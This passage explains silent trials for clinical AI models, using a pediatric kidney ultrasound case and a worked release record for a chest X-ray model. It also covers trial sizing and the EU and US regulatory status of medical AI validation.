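In a silent trial, a model runs on live data while the people making decisions can't see its output. For the X-ray model, a hospital could do it this way:

1. Freeze the model, its threshold and the software that prepares the images. Write down what would count as a pass.
2. Connect the model to the live stream of X-rays. Record every score, delay, missing value and rejected image, and hide them all from the doctors who treat the patients.
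3. Find out later who had the disease. Check patients the model cleared as well as those it flagged, because otherwise nobody can calculate recall.
4. Compare the results with the written criteria, for each type of machine and each group of patients.
5. If anything needs repair, fix it and repeat the trial on new patients.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they developed at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random test set. When they ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, and it flagged all 523 kidneys as needing surgery.

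The file format caused the low AUROC. The training images were JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, and the new ones were PNG files, which don't. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without any retraining. They had first suspected differences between the patients, because the new infants were younger, at an average of 35 weeks compared with 61, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

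Testing on archived images in the old format would not have exposed this fault. The first trial also shows why the fifth step matters, because its patients became development data once the team had used the trial to find the repair. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial, in which the version that uses only images had an AUROC of 0.92, a recall of 99% and a specificity of 52%.

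The second trial was still small. It included 75 kidneys that needed surgery, from 28 patients. The reported recall of 100% for girls was based on six kidneys.

The length of a silent trial depends mainly on how rare the disease is:

days = diseased patients needed / (patients per day × prevalence)

Measuring a recall near 90% to within five percentage points requires 140 diseased patients. A hospital that takes 40 suitable X-rays a day would need 35 days to find them at 10% prevalence, 350 days at 1% and almost ten years at 0.1%. Confirming each diagnosis takes additional time.

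When the disease is that rare, several hospitals can run the trial together. Alternatively, the tester can measure recall on archived cases sent through the same live software and use a shorter silent trial for everything else. Even at 0.1% prevalence, a 35-day trial would include about 1,400 patients, enough to measure specificity to within about one percentage point and to find faults that affect many images.

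*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* says a silent trial can measure missing data, drift, delays and the number of alerts without changing care. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds how often the model is used on patients it wasn't designed for. Nobody sees the alerts during a silent trial, so they can't distort the labels by influencing doctors' orders, as they might have in the sepsis study.

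For the same reason, a silent trial can't show what doctors will do with the alerts. They may ignore them after too many false alarms, or trust them too much and stop checking patients themselves. Finding out whether patients do better requires a later study in which doctors see the output. Ideally that study would be randomised, though *AI as an intervention* points out that such trials are expensive. A silent trial also can't catch a fault that begins after it ends, so the hospital still needs to monitor for shifts.

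There is no standard way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in methods and measures and a lack of clear guidelines. A hospital that reads "passed a silent trial" in a sales document should ask how many patients with the disease the trial included, who set the pass mark, and when they set it.

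### A release record for the X-ray model

The results are useful only if the people who install the model know which conditions the results apply to. A release record lists those conditions and the pass mark chosen before the trial. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* similarly recommends specifying in advance what evidence will be used to decide whether to expand, revise or stop.

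The record below is for the hospital that wants to use the X-ray model on both fixed and portable machines. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag chest X-rays of adults at this hospital so that a radiologist reads them sooner. A radiologist still reads every image. |
| Excluded inputs | Patients under 18, other parts of the body, blank exposures, and any type of machine that has not passed the test |
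| Results | By site and machine, in the next table |
| Threshold and prevalence | The threshold gave 90% recall and 95% specificity on fixed machines. At 10% prevalence, 67% of alarms are correct. Review the threshold if prevalence falls below 5%, where fewer than half would be. |
| Rule for abstaining | Give no result if the image fails the body-part check or comes from an excluded patient or machine. Send it to the normal reading queue, marked "not assessed". |
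| Result that blocks release | For any site or machine, a 95% interval for recall that reaches below 80%, or more than 5% of eligible images left unassessed |

The hospital takes 40 suitable X-rays a day on fixed machines, where the prevalence is 10%, and 20 a day on portable ones, where it is 20%. That gives four diseased patients a day on each type of machine, so a 35-day silent trial includes 140 diseased patients from each.

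| Test | Diseased patients found | Recall (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another hospital, archived images, fixed machines | 180 of 200 | 90% (85–93%) | 95% (94–96%) |
| This hospital, silent trial, fixed machines | 126 of 140 | 90% (84–94%) | 95% (94–96%) |
| This hospital, silent trial, portable machines | 105 of 140 | 75% (67–81%) | 88% (85–90%) |

The model passes on fixed machines and fails on portable ones. The hospital can release it for fixed machines alone, provided that the software reads the machine type from each image file and blocks the model from running on images from portable machines. Relying on busy staff to remember the limit would not be enough. To add portable machines later, the developer has to improve the model and pass a new silent trial on them. A full record would also have rows for age, sex and any other group named beforehand.

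It is worth checking how often the pass mark would give the wrong decision. With 140 diseased patients, the model has to find at least 122 to keep the lower end of the interval above 80%. A model with a true recall of 90% has about a nine in ten chance of doing so, while one with a true recall of 80% has about a 2% chance. With 35 diseased patients, even a model that found 32 (91%) would fail, because the interval would start at about 78%.

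The record should also state what happened to the images for which the model gave no result. If the model gives no result for 5% of eligible patients with the disease and detects 90% of the rest, it detects 85.5% of all eligible patients with the disease. Leaving out the patients without a result would hide this difference, as with the sepsis patients who had no blood count.

### Binding duties and official advice

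The law in Europe and the United States requires some of these checks, but much of the detail is advice. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding law, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet | Data quality, accuracy and robustness |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding now | Clinical evidence for medical devices, including software |
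| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding now | Authorisation and control of medical devices |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI devices | Advice | How to test a device and what to submit |

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Developers must examine the data for biases and gaps. They must also take account of the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A developer who tested only on fixed machines would find it hard to meet that duty for a hospital that uses portable ones.

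Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. Neither article sets a minimum recall or requires a silent trial or a test at an outside hospital. Article 9 requires testing before release against measures and thresholds defined in advance.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a developer can treat the articles as a checklist, but the Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence.

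US federal law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The X-ray model would therefore need to meet the FDA's requirements before sale. Manufacturers of such software usually have to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, but this does not show that it works at a particular hospital.

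The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and reporting results for subgroups and measures of uncertainty. A manufacturer may use another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, such as retuning a model at each hospital. The guidance is advisory, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can skip a new application only for changes that follow the plan.

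Regulators can authorise a device that has not been shown to help patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, and found that three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. They searched public records, so they would have missed tests that manufacturers kept private. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the results of any such tests and make the purchase depend on its own silent trial.
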